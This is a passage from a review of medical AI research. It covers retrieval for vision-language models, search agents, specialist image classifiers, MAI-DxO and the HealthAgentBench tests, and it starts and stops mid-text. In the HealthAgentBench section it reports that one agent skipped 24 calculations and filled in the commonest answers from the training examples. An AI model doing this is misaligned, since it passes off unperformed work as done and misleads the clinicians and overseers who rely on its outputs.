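p(answer) = w₁ × p(answer with case 1) + w₂ × p(answer with case 2) + …

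The weights w depend on each case's similarity to the patient's image and add up to 1. If one case has a weight of 0.6 and leads to a 90% probability of "yes", and another has a weight of 0.4 and leads to 20%, the combined probability is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%.

Mazor and Hope tested this on five image classification datasets (breast ultrasound, skin, two kinds of retinal data and children's chest X-rays) and on three datasets of image questions, including VQA-RAD and SLAKE. The table gives average accuracy in percent and, for the image questions, covers only those with a fixed set of answers.

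| | Classification, Qwen2-VL | Classification, Pixtral | Questions, Qwen2-VL | Questions, Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59 | 61 | 81 | 81 |
| Fine-tuned model, ordinary search | 64 | 64 | 85 | 83 |
| Search trained for the model | 67 | 67 | 87 | 85 |

Training the search improved results by 2 to 3 points over ordinary retrieval. Mazor and Hope tested whether the content of the retrieved cases mattered by replacing them with random ones. On skin images, Qwen2-VL had an F1 of 27 without retrieval, 39 with random cases and 50 with retrieved cases. On VQA-RAD, the accuracies were 74%, 77% and 79% respectively, which suggests that much of the gain there didn't depend on finding the right cases.

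### Pages as pictures

Guidelines and articles often put doses, thresholds and decision rules in tables or flowcharts. Software that extracts the text can lose the link between a number and its row and column headings. One solution is to store each page as an image and have a vision-language model read it.

*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) describes MedVRAG, a system that searches images of about 350,000 pages from 18,000 PubMed Central articles. The questions are text-only, so the system processes images of pages but not of patients.

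One vector can't capture everything on a full page, so MedVRAG stores about 103 vectors per page, each for one patch of it. The question has one vector for each token. The score of a page is the sum of two averages:

score = average over tokens of the best-matching patch + average over patches of the best-matching token

The word "emphysema" in a question can match the one table row that mentions the disease, even if the rest of the page is about something else. The second average lowers the score of pages with a lot of unrelated content. The search keeps 2,000 pages, and a language model narrows them to 100 using short summaries. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, then gets the top 10 pages as images, along with 20 of the summaries.

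Averaged over four sets of exam and research questions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 72.8% without retrieval, 75.1% with passages of extracted text, and 76.1% with page images. Letting the model search up to three times and keep notes raised this to 78.6%. The 1-point difference between page images and text comes from a single run without confidence intervals, and part of it may be due to summaries that only the page-image version received.

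One rater looked at 100 MedQA questions that the full system got right and the text version got wrong. The deciding evidence was in a table for 39 questions and in a figure for 20, and depended on the page layout for the other 41. This fits the idea behind the system, but the full system also searched repeatedly, so the count can't show that the pictures made the difference.

### What the sources contain

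Retrieval can only help if someone has written the missing item down. Xiong and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, MIRAGE, shows how much this matters. It is unrelated to *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues' study of models that describe missing images. MIRAGE is text-only and has 7,663 questions from three sets of exam questions and two sets of questions about research findings. It leaves out the abstracts that normally come with the questions in PubMedQA, one of the research sets, so that the search has to find them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

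| Test | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with retrieval | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (exams) | 89.4 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 75.5 |
| MedQA (exams) | 84.0 | 82.8 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| MedMCQA (exams) | 69.9 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 58.0 |
| PubMedQA (research) | 39.6 | 70.6 | 36.0 | 67.4 |
| BioASQ (research) | 84.3 | 92.6 | 74.3 | 90.3 |

With retrieval, GPT-4's average score rose by 6.5 points. The whole gain came from the two research sets, and its scores fell on all three exams. Each PubMedQA question is about the result of one study, and the search ranked the right abstract first for about 80% of these questions. But there may be no single passage that answers an exam question, which describes a patient.

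The collection also has to suit the question. With retrieval from only the textbooks, GPT-3.5's accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 36% to about 30%, because textbooks don't report the results of individual studies.

Written sources are much less useful when a model has trouble recognizing what an image shows. MedGemma got most of a set of skin photographs wrong even when the prompt included a correct description of each disease's appearance. A real search would first have to find those descriptions.

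### Finding the right passage

Even when the item is in the collection, the search often misses it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), a text-only study in which 18 medical experts made 80,482 judgements. It used 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of US licensing exams. The researchers split each reference answer into the facts a good answer must contain, and the experts checked whether each of the top 16 retrieved passages contained any of them.

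Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. On average, the passages covered 41% of the necessary facts, and only 28% for the exam questions. The collection had more than 50 million passages from PubMed, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia, and the questions were about established medicine, so it probably contained most of the facts.

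As in the example of the three passages, the cause is that similarity search finds text on the same topic as the question, while the fact that decides a case may be about something not mentioned in the question. The search can even get the topic wrong. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, it returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

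One remedy is to have the model draft an answer and search with that instead of the question. If the draft describes a lung collapse in a patient with emphysema as secondary, passage C ranks higher in the results. Kim and colleagues combined this with a filter, trained on the experts' judgements, that removes irrelevant passages. On 27 of the JAMA cases, the share of necessary facts covered by the top eight passages rose from 34% to 41%.

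But now the search depends on the model's first guess. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection. The model's first guess was a virus, parvovirus B19, so the search was for evidence about parvovirus and returned nothing on ehrlichiosis. The search found no relevant passage for six of the 27 cases, compared with five before.

If a vision-language model misreads a scan before searching, the passages it retrieves about other causes of chest pain may all be correct, but they will make its wrong answer look better supported.

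Searching with the image itself avoids this dependence on the model's words. In the best case, the search encoder captures the thin line that the model misses, and the search gives the model written reports that patients with similar images had a collapsed lung.

Image retrieval only works if the search encoder is good enough, so the recognition problem moves from the vision-language model to the encoder. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious limit. The general-purpose encoders they tested captured much of the relevant detail in chest X-rays, but without training on the dataset, simple similarity scores didn't reflect it. Two X-rays can score as similar because the patients have the same build or the same tubes in their chests, while a thin line at the edge of one lung may hardly affect the score.

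Several groups have tried to correct for the weaknesses of retrieving by similarity. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MedICL*, point out that a chest CT can look similar to a chest X-ray and still be a bad example to imitate, so they first filter past cases by type of scan and body part. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Making Medical Vision-Language Models Think Causally Across Modalities*, argue that retrieving by similarity brings in coincidental associations, so they rank reports partly by a graph of which findings point to which diagnoses. Their accuracy on two sets of chest X-ray questions was 0.6 and 1.3 points above MMed-RAG's. However, they copied MMed-RAG's scores from its paper and used a different image encoder, so differences this small are weak evidence that the graph helps.

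Mazor and Hope's method goes further by training the search, which changes what counts as similar. They had GPT-5.2 compare the cases found before and after this training. With Qwen2-VL, GPT-5.2 rated the trained search better in 41% of comparisons, the original better in 26%, and the rest as ties. But the training needs labelled images of the disease, just as fine-tuning does. A tumour with almost no published photographs would provide little to train the search on and few past cases to find.

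### When a passage misleads the model

Retrieved reports describe other patients, so a model that copies from them may give answers that don't fit the patient being examined. Xia and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med-1.5 for this by replacing the patient's image with a noisy, unrelated one while keeping the reports retrieved for the original. Among the questions that the model got wrong from the unrelated image alone, it gave the original patient's correct answer 55% of the time when it also had the reports, presumably by copying from them. After MMed-RAG's fine-tuning, which penalizes this behaviour, the figure was 28%.

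Copying from a past patient's report is harmful only when that patient had a different condition. In Xia and colleagues' *RULE* experiments, relying too much on the retrieved reports caused between 47% and 59% of the errors made with retrieval. The later *MMed-RAG* paper reports a rate of 43% before its fix and 8% after, but these figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines them in one place as the share of correct answers that retrieval made wrong and in another as a share of errors.

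The model's answer about an image can also change depending on which past case it is shown. With Qwen2-VL, Mazor and Hope found that this happened for 3% of breast ultrasound images, 51% of skin images and 93% of the images in one retinal set. On the images with conflicting answers, training the search raised average accuracy from 45% to 58%.

Mazor and Hope also calculated how accurate the models would be if someone who knew the right answer picked the best retrieved case each time. Average accuracy on the image questions would rise from 87% to 91% for Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 92% for Pixtral. They take this as a sign that useful information gets lost among worse cases. The argument is weak for yes/no questions, because when two cases lead to opposite answers, one of them has to be right. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to choose the most informative case, it generally did worse than combining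 all the answers.

Text passages cause similar problems. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answer their 200 questions, with and without retrieval, and cite their sources. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages the models cited were relevant. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without any factual error fell from 68% to 62%, a difference of 12 answers that may be partly due to chance.

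When the search had found a necessary fact and GPT-4o cited the passage, its answers included 67% of such facts, compared with 64% without retrieval. When the search hadn't found the fact, retrieval lowered the share included from 58% to 56% for GPT-4o and from 47% to 39% for Llama. The models could supply some of these facts from their weights, but left them out when given other text.

The number and order of passages also affect accuracy. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 needed more than eight passages before retrieval helped on exam questions, and that accuracy could drop again beyond 32. On PubMedQA, one passage was enough, and adding more lowered accuracy. Accuracy was lowest when the decisive passage was in the middle of the list.

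A passage that is plainly wrong does the most damage. In *ClashEval* (2024), a text-only study, GPT-4o adopted the supplied document's answer 90% of the time when only the document was right, and 61% of the time when the document was wrong and GPT-4o's own answer was right. Claude Opus adopted the document's wrong answer 31% of the time and was just as good as GPT-4o at accepting correct documents, so a model can be much better at resisting bad sources without becoming worse at using good ones.

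### Why the strongest models gain least

These rates help to explain why retrieval can make a good model worse. Let a be the model's accuracy on its own and c the share of questions for which the retrieved passage gives the right answer. Suppose that the passage otherwise gives a wrong answer, and that its errors are unrelated to the model's. GPT-4o abandoned its own correct answer 67% of the time in *ClashEval*, counting the cases where it ended up with a third answer, so:

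gain = (1 − a) × c × 0.90

loss = a × (1 − c) × 0.67

If a model is right half the time, retrieval breaks even when the passages are right about 43% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, the passages have to be right 87% of the time. The actual thresholds are probably lower, because most bad passages are irrelevant rather than wrong, and irrelevant text is easier to ignore. But a stronger model still needs more reliable passages, because it has fewer errors for retrieval to correct and more correct answers that bad passages could change.

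Kim and colleagues' larger tests follow this pattern. They compared both ordinary retrieval and their improved version against a baseline without retrieval, using 2,374 exam and research questions and 1,278 JAMA cases, all text-only. The table shows the change in accuracy from that baseline, in points.

| Model | Questions, ordinary | Questions, improved | JAMA, ordinary | JAMA, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
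| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy on the exam and research questions for six of the nine models in the study. The improved version beat ordinary retrieval for all nine, but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with it than with no retrieval. MedGemma-27B gained about as much as general-purpose models of similar accuracy, so medical training didn't seem to make it better at using the retrieved passages.

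Smaller models also benefited on real hospital records. When Llama-3.1-8B was given the notes of 2,019 dermatology consultations, without photographs, improved retrieval raised the accuracy of its first diagnosis by 10.5 percentage points. Hospitals that must run a small model on their own computers for privacy reasons could benefit a lot. However, in 40 cases that dermatologists checked, retrieval did not reduce the number in which the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis, which was six with or without it.

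*MRAG* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, is more favourable to retrieval. Retrieval made language models significantly more reliable on all of its tasks, and larger models benefited more. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two findings could both hold for models at different levels of capability. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, PMC-LLaMA, a small medical model, gained only 0.5 points on average, while GPT-3.5 gained 10.9 and GPT-4 gained 6.5. The usual 32 passages come to about 7,000 tokens, and PMC-LLaMA accepts only 2,048. A model has to be capable enough to use the retrieved passages, but beyond some level of capability it already has most of their content in its weights.

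The second half of that explanation applies only to knowledge available when the model was trained. Nearly all of these tests cover established medicine, where a frontier model needs the least help. Kim and colleagues say that recent guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and the patient's record are the best reasons to use retrieval, and that benchmarks like theirs rarely include them. GPT-5.4's losses on the JAMA cases are a good reason not to add 16 passages to every prompt, but they are little reason to withhold the emphysema patient's record. No model can determine that his collapse is secondary without it.

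## Agents that search repeatedly and consult specialist models

A model that searches only once has to answer without any passage the search missed, but an agent can search again. For the man with emphysema, the first search returned the rule that many patients with mild symptoms can go home. That rule doesn't cover the lung disease in his record, so an agent could search next for "pneumothorax with emphysema". The passage recommending a chest tube would then probably rank near the top.

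An agent adds four things to single-pass retrieval:

- It splits the question into parts and searches for each one.
- It searches again, using what the earlier results contained.
- It calls other programs, such as one that measures the heart on an X-ray.
- It decides when to stop and answer.

To search or consult a specialist model, the vision-language model generates an instruction, such as a search term, instead of an answer. Software carries out the instruction, appends the result to the prompt and runs the vision-language model again. This continues until the vision-language model generates an answer or reaches a limit.

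Repeated searching helps most when the searches fail for different reasons. If each search has a 40% chance of finding the decisive passage, four independent searches would find it 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the time. But the same model writes all four queries, so the searches aren't independent, and one misreading of an X-ray can misdirect them all.

### A question about a mass in the heart

Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, built a search loop for radiology and tested it on text-only questions, which describe the scans in words. One question concerns a patient with symptoms throughout the body and a dark mass in the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, next to the wall between the two atria. The options are three kinds of tumour (myxoma, papillary fibroelastoma and rhabdomyosarcoma)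 and a blood clot. The loop processes the question as follows:

1. Mistral Large, a general-purpose language model, reduces the question to medical keywords. This keeps phrases such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?" out of the search.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, divides the work into four parts, one for each possible diagnosis.
3. For each part, it searches Radiopaedia, a free radiology reference site. It starts with the diagnosis alone, such as "cardiac myxoma", and then adds details of the case, such as the position of the mass. If the results are poor, it simplifies the search or tries synonyms. After four unsuccessful attempts, it records that it lacks evidence and stops.
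4. It writes a section on each diagnosis, with the evidence for and against it and links to the sources.
5. It joins the sections into a report with a conclusion that compares the diagnoses but doesn't choose one.
6. The model under test receives the question and the report, and picks an answer.

Because the loop researches all four diagnoses in the answer options, one wrong first guess can't misdirect the whole search the way it did for the child with ehrlichiosis. This protection depends on the options always including the right diagnosis. A doctor with a new patient has no such list, so the model would have to propose the candidates itself and could leave out the right one.

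### Results for 25 models

Wind and colleagues tested 25 models on 104 questions in July and August 2025. They compared the loop with direct answers and with single-pass retrieval from the same website. The table shows average accuracy in percent, calculated from each model's number of correct answers. It leaves out Qwen2.5-14B, which fell between the size groups. That model's accuracy rose from 68% to 72% with the loop.

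| Models | Direct answer | Ordinary retrieval | Search loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 small general-purpose models | 52 | 57 | 64 |
| 7 mid-sized general-purpose models | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| 6 very large general-purpose models | 80 | 80 | 83 |
| 4 medical models | 67 | 67 | 75 |

All four medical models, two versions of MedGemma and two of the Llama 3-based Med42, improved with the loop. MedGemma-27B's accuracy rose from 71% to 81% and MedGemma-4B's from 56% to 66%. Ordinary retrieval gave the medical models no significant gain and lowered MedGemma-4B's accuracy to 52%.

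Among general-purpose models, the strongest again improved least. The 3-point rise for the very large models could be due to chance. GPT-5 went from 85 correct answers to 92, while DeepSeek-R1 went from 85 to 83. The test is too small to reveal much about any single model, and only two of the 25 models, both small ones, improved by more than chance could explain.

The content of the reports seems to have mattered. A radiologist judged 48 of the 104 reports relevant, excluding any with incorrect or off-topic material. On those 48 questions, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. On the other 56, the published averages imply a rise of only about 3 points, so a longer prompt alone explains little of the gain. Even with a relevant report, GPT-5 and MedGemma-27B each got 3 of the 48 questions wrong, and MedGemma-4B got 18 wrong.

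The same radiologist, who had seven years of experience, also took the test. He scored 51% unaided and 68% with the reports, which suggests that the reports contained information a specialist could use.

It is less clear whether the tested models could have run the loop themselves, because GPT-4o-mini did the searching and wrote the report for all of them. Small models therefore received GPT-4o-mini's analysis along with the evidence, which could account for part of the largest gain, Ministral-8B's rise from 47% to 66%. GPT-5, in contrast, had a weaker model selecting its evidence.

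The comparison with ordinary retrieval is also somewhat uneven. Ordinary retrieval chose passages by their similarity to the question, while the loop searched for each answer option by name. Models using ordinary retrieval were also prompted to say if they didn't know, and that response was graded as wrong.

Repeated searches raised MedVRAG's score on text-only questions by 2.5 points. This comparison isolates the effect of repetition better because the model and the sources stayed the same.

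Wind and colleagues repeated their test on 65 new questions in the style of German radiology board exams. Average accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, but only the small models improved significantly as a group. Many models already did well on these questions, which left less room for improvement.

The loop also increased the average time per answer on the first set of questions from 54 seconds to 324. Qwen3-235B got one more question right with the loop, but its time per question rose from less than two minutes to 28.

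### Consulting a specialist image model

These searches all start from findings already described in words, so they can't help a model that misses the thin line on an X-ray. A specialist image model can help because it examines the X-ray itself. Developers train it for one narrow task, such as detecting a fixed list of chest findings, and software adds its output to the general model's prompt as text.

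Suppose an agent receives the X-ray of the man with emphysema. It calls a chest X-ray classifier, which returns a pneumothorax score of 0.93 (an invented figure). A second program outlines the air around the lung and measures a rim of 3 centimetres. Because his record lists emphysema, the agent looks up secondary collapses in the guideline and recommends a drain. The general model does not have to link the line in the image to the words "collapsed lung", because the classifier has already done so.

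Consulting a specialist model could help a general model a lot. On children's chest X-rays, MedGemma 1.5's encoder trained alone as a classifier beat the whole fine-tuned model by 15 points, so a general model that copied such a classifier's answers would gain as much. An expert's written summary of the images helped GPT-5 even more on Yao and colleagues' radiology cases. A specialist program would help less than the summary did, because a list of labels contains less information and some of the labels will be wrong.

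In *GSCo*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of collaboration with images. They combined MedDr, a medical model with 40 billion parameters, with small specialist models they trained for individual datasets. For each new image, the specialist predicts a diagnosis and finds the most similar past cases. MedDr then makes the final diagnosis using the image, the prediction and the past cases.

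The test covered 20 sets of diagnostic images, including X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. On every set that MedDr hadn't trained on, the combination beat both MedDr alone and the specialist alone.

The win over MedDr alone is unsurprising, because the specialists had trained for those datasets and MedDr hadn't. The combination also beat the specialists, which is more informative, because the scores would have been the same if MedDr had only copied their predictions. Either MedDr's own reading of the image or the similar cases must have corrected some of the specialists' errors.

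*GSCo* follows a fixed procedure and consults the specialist model every time. In VILA-M3 and MedRAX, the language model decides when to call one. VILA-M3 is a vision-language model trained to call specialist image models. MedRAX is a chest X-ray agent that connects an existing general-purpose model to several image programs.

Leaving this decision to the model is more flexible, but it can bring back the recognition gap. If the model misreads an X-ray as normal, it may not call a program that measures collapsed lungs. A hospital could avoid this by running the chest classifier on every chest X-ray.

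### When the specialist is wrong

A general model improves on a specialist only if it can distinguish the specialist's errors from its correct answers. Suppose a specialist answers a yes/no question correctly for 90 of 100 X-rays. If the general model always copies it, the general model also gets 90 right. If it instead overrules half of the 10 wrong answers and a tenth of the 90 right ones, it corrects 5 and spoils 9, so it gets only 86 right. To score above 90, it has to overrule wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it overrules right ones.

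A model with a recognition gap has little in the image to help it decide which of a specialist model's answers to overrule. It may still have other evidence, such as an earlier report or a patient history that makes the specialist's diagnosis unlikely.

*The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* found that models also tend to follow text that conflicts with the image. A general model would therefore often repeat a specialist model's mistake, and the written explanation could make it look as if both systems had reached the same answer independently.

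Some of these mistakes are predictable. If most of the collapsed lungs in a classifier's training images appear alongside a chest drain, the classifier may learn to detect the drain. It would then do well on a test set from the same hospital but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. Kale and Bajwa's probes may have relied on drains in the same way.

The agent can also call the wrong specialist. If it sent a diabetic patient's scan to RetinaVLM, which was trained only on macular degeneration, it could get a confident answer about macular degeneration when the patient had diabetic eye disease. Telling the general model which conditions each specialist can detect might reduce such errors, but the general model would still have to recognize roughly what kind of problem the scan shows.

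### MAI-DxO and its simulated patients

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic agent, works on the different problem of gathering facts about a patient. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes how the agent makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. At each step, the panel asks the patient a question, orders a test or gives a diagnosis. It also checks the cost of its plan and its own reasoning before continuing.

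The simulation starts with limited information about the patient. According to Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*, the agent asks questions and orders specific tests to work towards a diagnosis. It can therefore fill gaps in that information by itself if it asks for the right thing. Most exam questions don't test this skill because they supply all the relevant facts at the start.

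*Science* published the latest results in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that physicians without reference materials got only 22% of the 304 hard cases right. Looking things up may therefore have helped the doctors considerably, but they still got most of the hard cases wrong.

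IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that hospitals usually refer such cases to specialists or teams from several departments, and that no such specialists took part. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison in this respect. They also come from a database of hospital visits instead of published articles, so a model is less likely to have learned the answers in training.

The lead over doctors doesn't show how much the agent loop contributed. Measuring that requires comparing the same language model with and without the loop. Microsoft AI said in 2025 that MAI-DxO improved every model it tested. But according to IT之家, the data in the *Science* study show that much of the improvement in diagnosis came from stronger underlying models, with the loop adding to it. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The loop therefore shouldn't be credited with the whole 47-point lead on the hard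 cases.

The 83% is also weak evidence that the system can read scans. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the 2025 version of MAI-DxO as text-only. If it orders a chest X-ray, it receives a written result, such as "collapsed right lung", so it could do very well without being able to detect a collapsed lung in an image. The 2026 test again used 304 cases from the same journal, so it probably worked the same way.

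A correct diagnosis in a simulation does not show that patients would do better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study estimated the cost of tests but did not establish patient outcomes. Yesil's *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026) reports that trials are starting at the Mayo Clinic and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients there may forget symptoms and test results may be missing, which simulated cases don't reproduce well.

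### Agents that have to read the scans themselves

HealthAgentBench, a test from Microsoft Research, places an agent in a computer environment with a patient's original scans and records, some general software and no internet access. The agent has to decide which files to open, which slices of a scan to display and when to submit an answer.

The first version, from June 2026, had 54 tasks, and the best agent completed about 42% of them, according to 科技行者's *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场* (2026). Liu and colleagues gave the October revision's 75 tasks to three GPT and three Claude models. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 57%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 51% each. The set of tasks changed between versions, so the rise from 42% to 57% doesn't measure progress precisely.

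Success varied greatly with the type of data. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the worst and best agents completed in six of the nine categories.

| Task | Requirement for success | Worst agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a faulty chest X-ray report | No clinically significant errors left | 30 | 60 |
| Identify findings on a chest CT | Every listed finding right | 10 | 30 |
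| Identify torn knee ligaments and cartilage on MRI | Six yes/no answers right | 0 | 20 |
| Mark the tumour on a microscope slide | F1 of at least 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Select the slides that contain a tumour | Exactly the right set | 20 | 60 |
| Answer questions from health records | Every answer right | 0 | 100 |

The scoring makes the agents look less accurate on CT and MRI than they are on single questions. Each MRI task covers two kinds of tear in three patients, and an agent fails the task if it gets any of the six questions wrong. If an agent answers each question correctly 76% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes 0.76⁶ = 19% of the tasks. Guessing would pass fewer than 2%. The best agents' 20% pass rate is therefore compatible with fairly good accuracy on individual questions, though still far from what a hospital would need.

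Each imaging category also has only ten tasks, and each agent attempted each task once. An agent that succeeded on two of the ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 6% to 51%. These results are too imprecise to rank the agents on MRI, but all six did badly on both MRI and CT.

More time with the images didn't solve the problem. Opus 5.5 spent an average of 34 minutes on each MRI task and passed two of the ten. Agents viewed slices from several directions and returned to uncertain cases, but still gave wrong answers. On CT scans, they often reported subtle findings, such as small nodules or mild emphysema, as absent. This looks like a recognition gap, since an agent can enlarge a nodule and still not identify it.

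Liu and colleagues are cautious about blaming recognition alone, because the way an agent displays and stores images may also matter. A long loop can lose evidence that the agent has already found. In one MRI task, the software removed earlier images from Sonnet 5.5's prompt to make room, and the model wrote that some of its descriptions no longer had an image to support them. It opened the images again, but its final answers were still wrong.

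The agents did much better at marking tumours on microscope slides. These images can be 100,000 pixels wide, far too large to process at once. Successful agents first examined the whole slide at low magnification and then enlarged suspicious areas. The loop helped with this image task because it recovered detail that is lost when a large image is shrunk. It can't help when the model has the detail but doesn't recognize what it shows.

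The agents had ordinary software for displaying and measuring images but no specialist models trained to find disease, so their CT and MRI results aren't evidence against the approach in *GSCo*. Adding a chest CT classifier to the same tasks would directly test whether the classifier can make up for the general model's poor recognition.

On health record tasks, agents' scores differed partly because of when they decided to stop working. One task combined 51 questions that the agents had also answered in smaller groups. Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly in both formats, and delegated parts of the combined task to four copies of itself. The older Opus 5 answered 48 correctly in the smaller groups but only 27 in the combined task, where it skipped 24 of the calculations and filled in the most common answers from the training examples instead.

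## Fine-tuning and retrieval compared directly

Most studies test either fine-tuning or retrieval, and their models, questions and prompts differ too much to compare their results. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested both in one text-only experiment. Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, its medically fine-tuned version, each answered the same 1,273 MedQA questions, once with retrieved passages in the prompt and once without.

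### Gemma and MedGemma, with and without passages

Buskila used versions of the models compressed to 4 bits per weight, because a student or a small clinic could run these locally. The passages came from the answer explanations in MedMCQA, a different collection of exam questions. The search program found up to three passages similar to the question and its four options and added them to the prompt, with a warning that they might be irrelevant. Each model answered every question three times in each condition, and the majority answer counted. The table shows accuracy in percent.

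| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3 | 51.4 |

Medical training added almost 7 points. To check whether chance could explain this, Buskila looked only at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. Without retrieval, only MedGemma was right on 231 questions and only Gemma on 144. If the models were equally good, these 375 questions should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

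(|231 − 144| − 1)² / (231 + 144) = 86² / 375 = 19.7

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and one as high as 19.7 less than once in 10,000 times.

The same test shows no clear effect of retrieval. The retrieved passages corrected 156 of Gemma's wrong answers but made 145 of its correct answers wrong, giving a test statistic of 0.33. For MedGemma, they corrected 124 answers and made 148 wrong, giving a statistic of 1.94.

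Many individual answers changed despite these small net effects. With passages in the prompt, Gemma went from wrong to right or from right to wrong on 301 questions, almost a quarter of the test. Both models nearly always repeated their answers when asked again, so randomness explains little of this. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, which may account for some of the changes. But the passages probably influenced the models, and they did about as much harm as good.

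The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from retrieval. Based on these counts, the true effect could be from about −2 to +3.5 points for Gemma and from −4.4 to +0.7 for MedGemma. GPT-3.5's 1.6-point gain on MedQA in Xiong and colleagues' benchmark is within Gemma's range.

### Why the result may not carry over

Buskila concludes that choosing a medical model is a more reliable way to improve a small system than adding retrieval. That seems right for MedQA, but the test favours MedGemma. Google trained MedGemma on questions from MedQA's training set, while the retrieval system used explanations written for a different exam. Buskila sees no reason to think that leaked test questions helped one model more than the other, but MedGemma could benefit from its training on similar questions even if no test questions leaked.

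The gain from medical training was also only half the 13.7 points that Google reported. Compression may have hurt one model more than the other. Buskila's prompts asked for answers in a fixed, machine-readable format, while Google's score for MedGemma benefited from extra computation.

Buskila suggests several reasons why retrieval failed. Exam questions mostly require combining findings, so even a relevant passage may not help much. The explanations cover many topics but aren't authoritative, and MedGemma may already have learned most of what they contain. A model with 4 billion parameters may also struggle to use three new passages while answering the question.

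The last reason can't be the full explanation, because MedGemma 4B gained 10 points on Wind and colleagues' text-only radiology questions when it was given reports that a stronger model had written after a multi-step search.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. MedQA covers established medicine, so the experiment compares fine-tuning and retrieval on fact gaps, and perhaps reasoning gaps, but not on information gaps, which fine-tuning can't close. MedQA also has no images, so the experiment can't show which method would help a model that misses a collapsed lung in an image.

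### Training a model to use what it retrieves

Developers can combine fine-tuning and retrieval. The simplest way is to add retrieval to a medical model, as Buskila did with MedGemma, but MedGemma wasn't trained to judge which retrieved passages to rely on.

Two systems for medical images, Xia and colleagues' *RULE* and the one by Mazor and Hope, combine the two methods by fine-tuning the model with retrieved cases in its prompt. In *RULE*, this fine-tuning added 7 to 9 points on chest X-rays over retrieval alone.

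These systems are the best evidence that fine-tuning and retrieval can work together on images, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Fine-tuning on a dataset's questions can raise scores even without retrieval. To separate the effects, researchers would need to test all four of Buskila's conditions: the original and the fine-tuned model, each with and without retrieval. If the fine-tuned model gained more from retrieval than the original did, that would show it had learned to use the reports.

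### Two products for doctors against three frontier models

Doctors mostly use retrieval through finished products. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions and cites its sources, and the company estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI is similar. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared both products with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the general-purpose models did better. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version in June 2026 with the newer models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

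All the tests were text-only. EMARKETER reports that on 500 MedQA questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, and that the other two general-purpose models also beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate. The researchers also used 500 HealthBench conversations and 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital system's GPT chatbot during their work. Twelve clinicians, three per answer, rated the answers to those 100 questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The HealthBench scores in this table come from EMARKETER, and the ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies.

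| System | HealthBench (%) | Clinicians' questions (average rating) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
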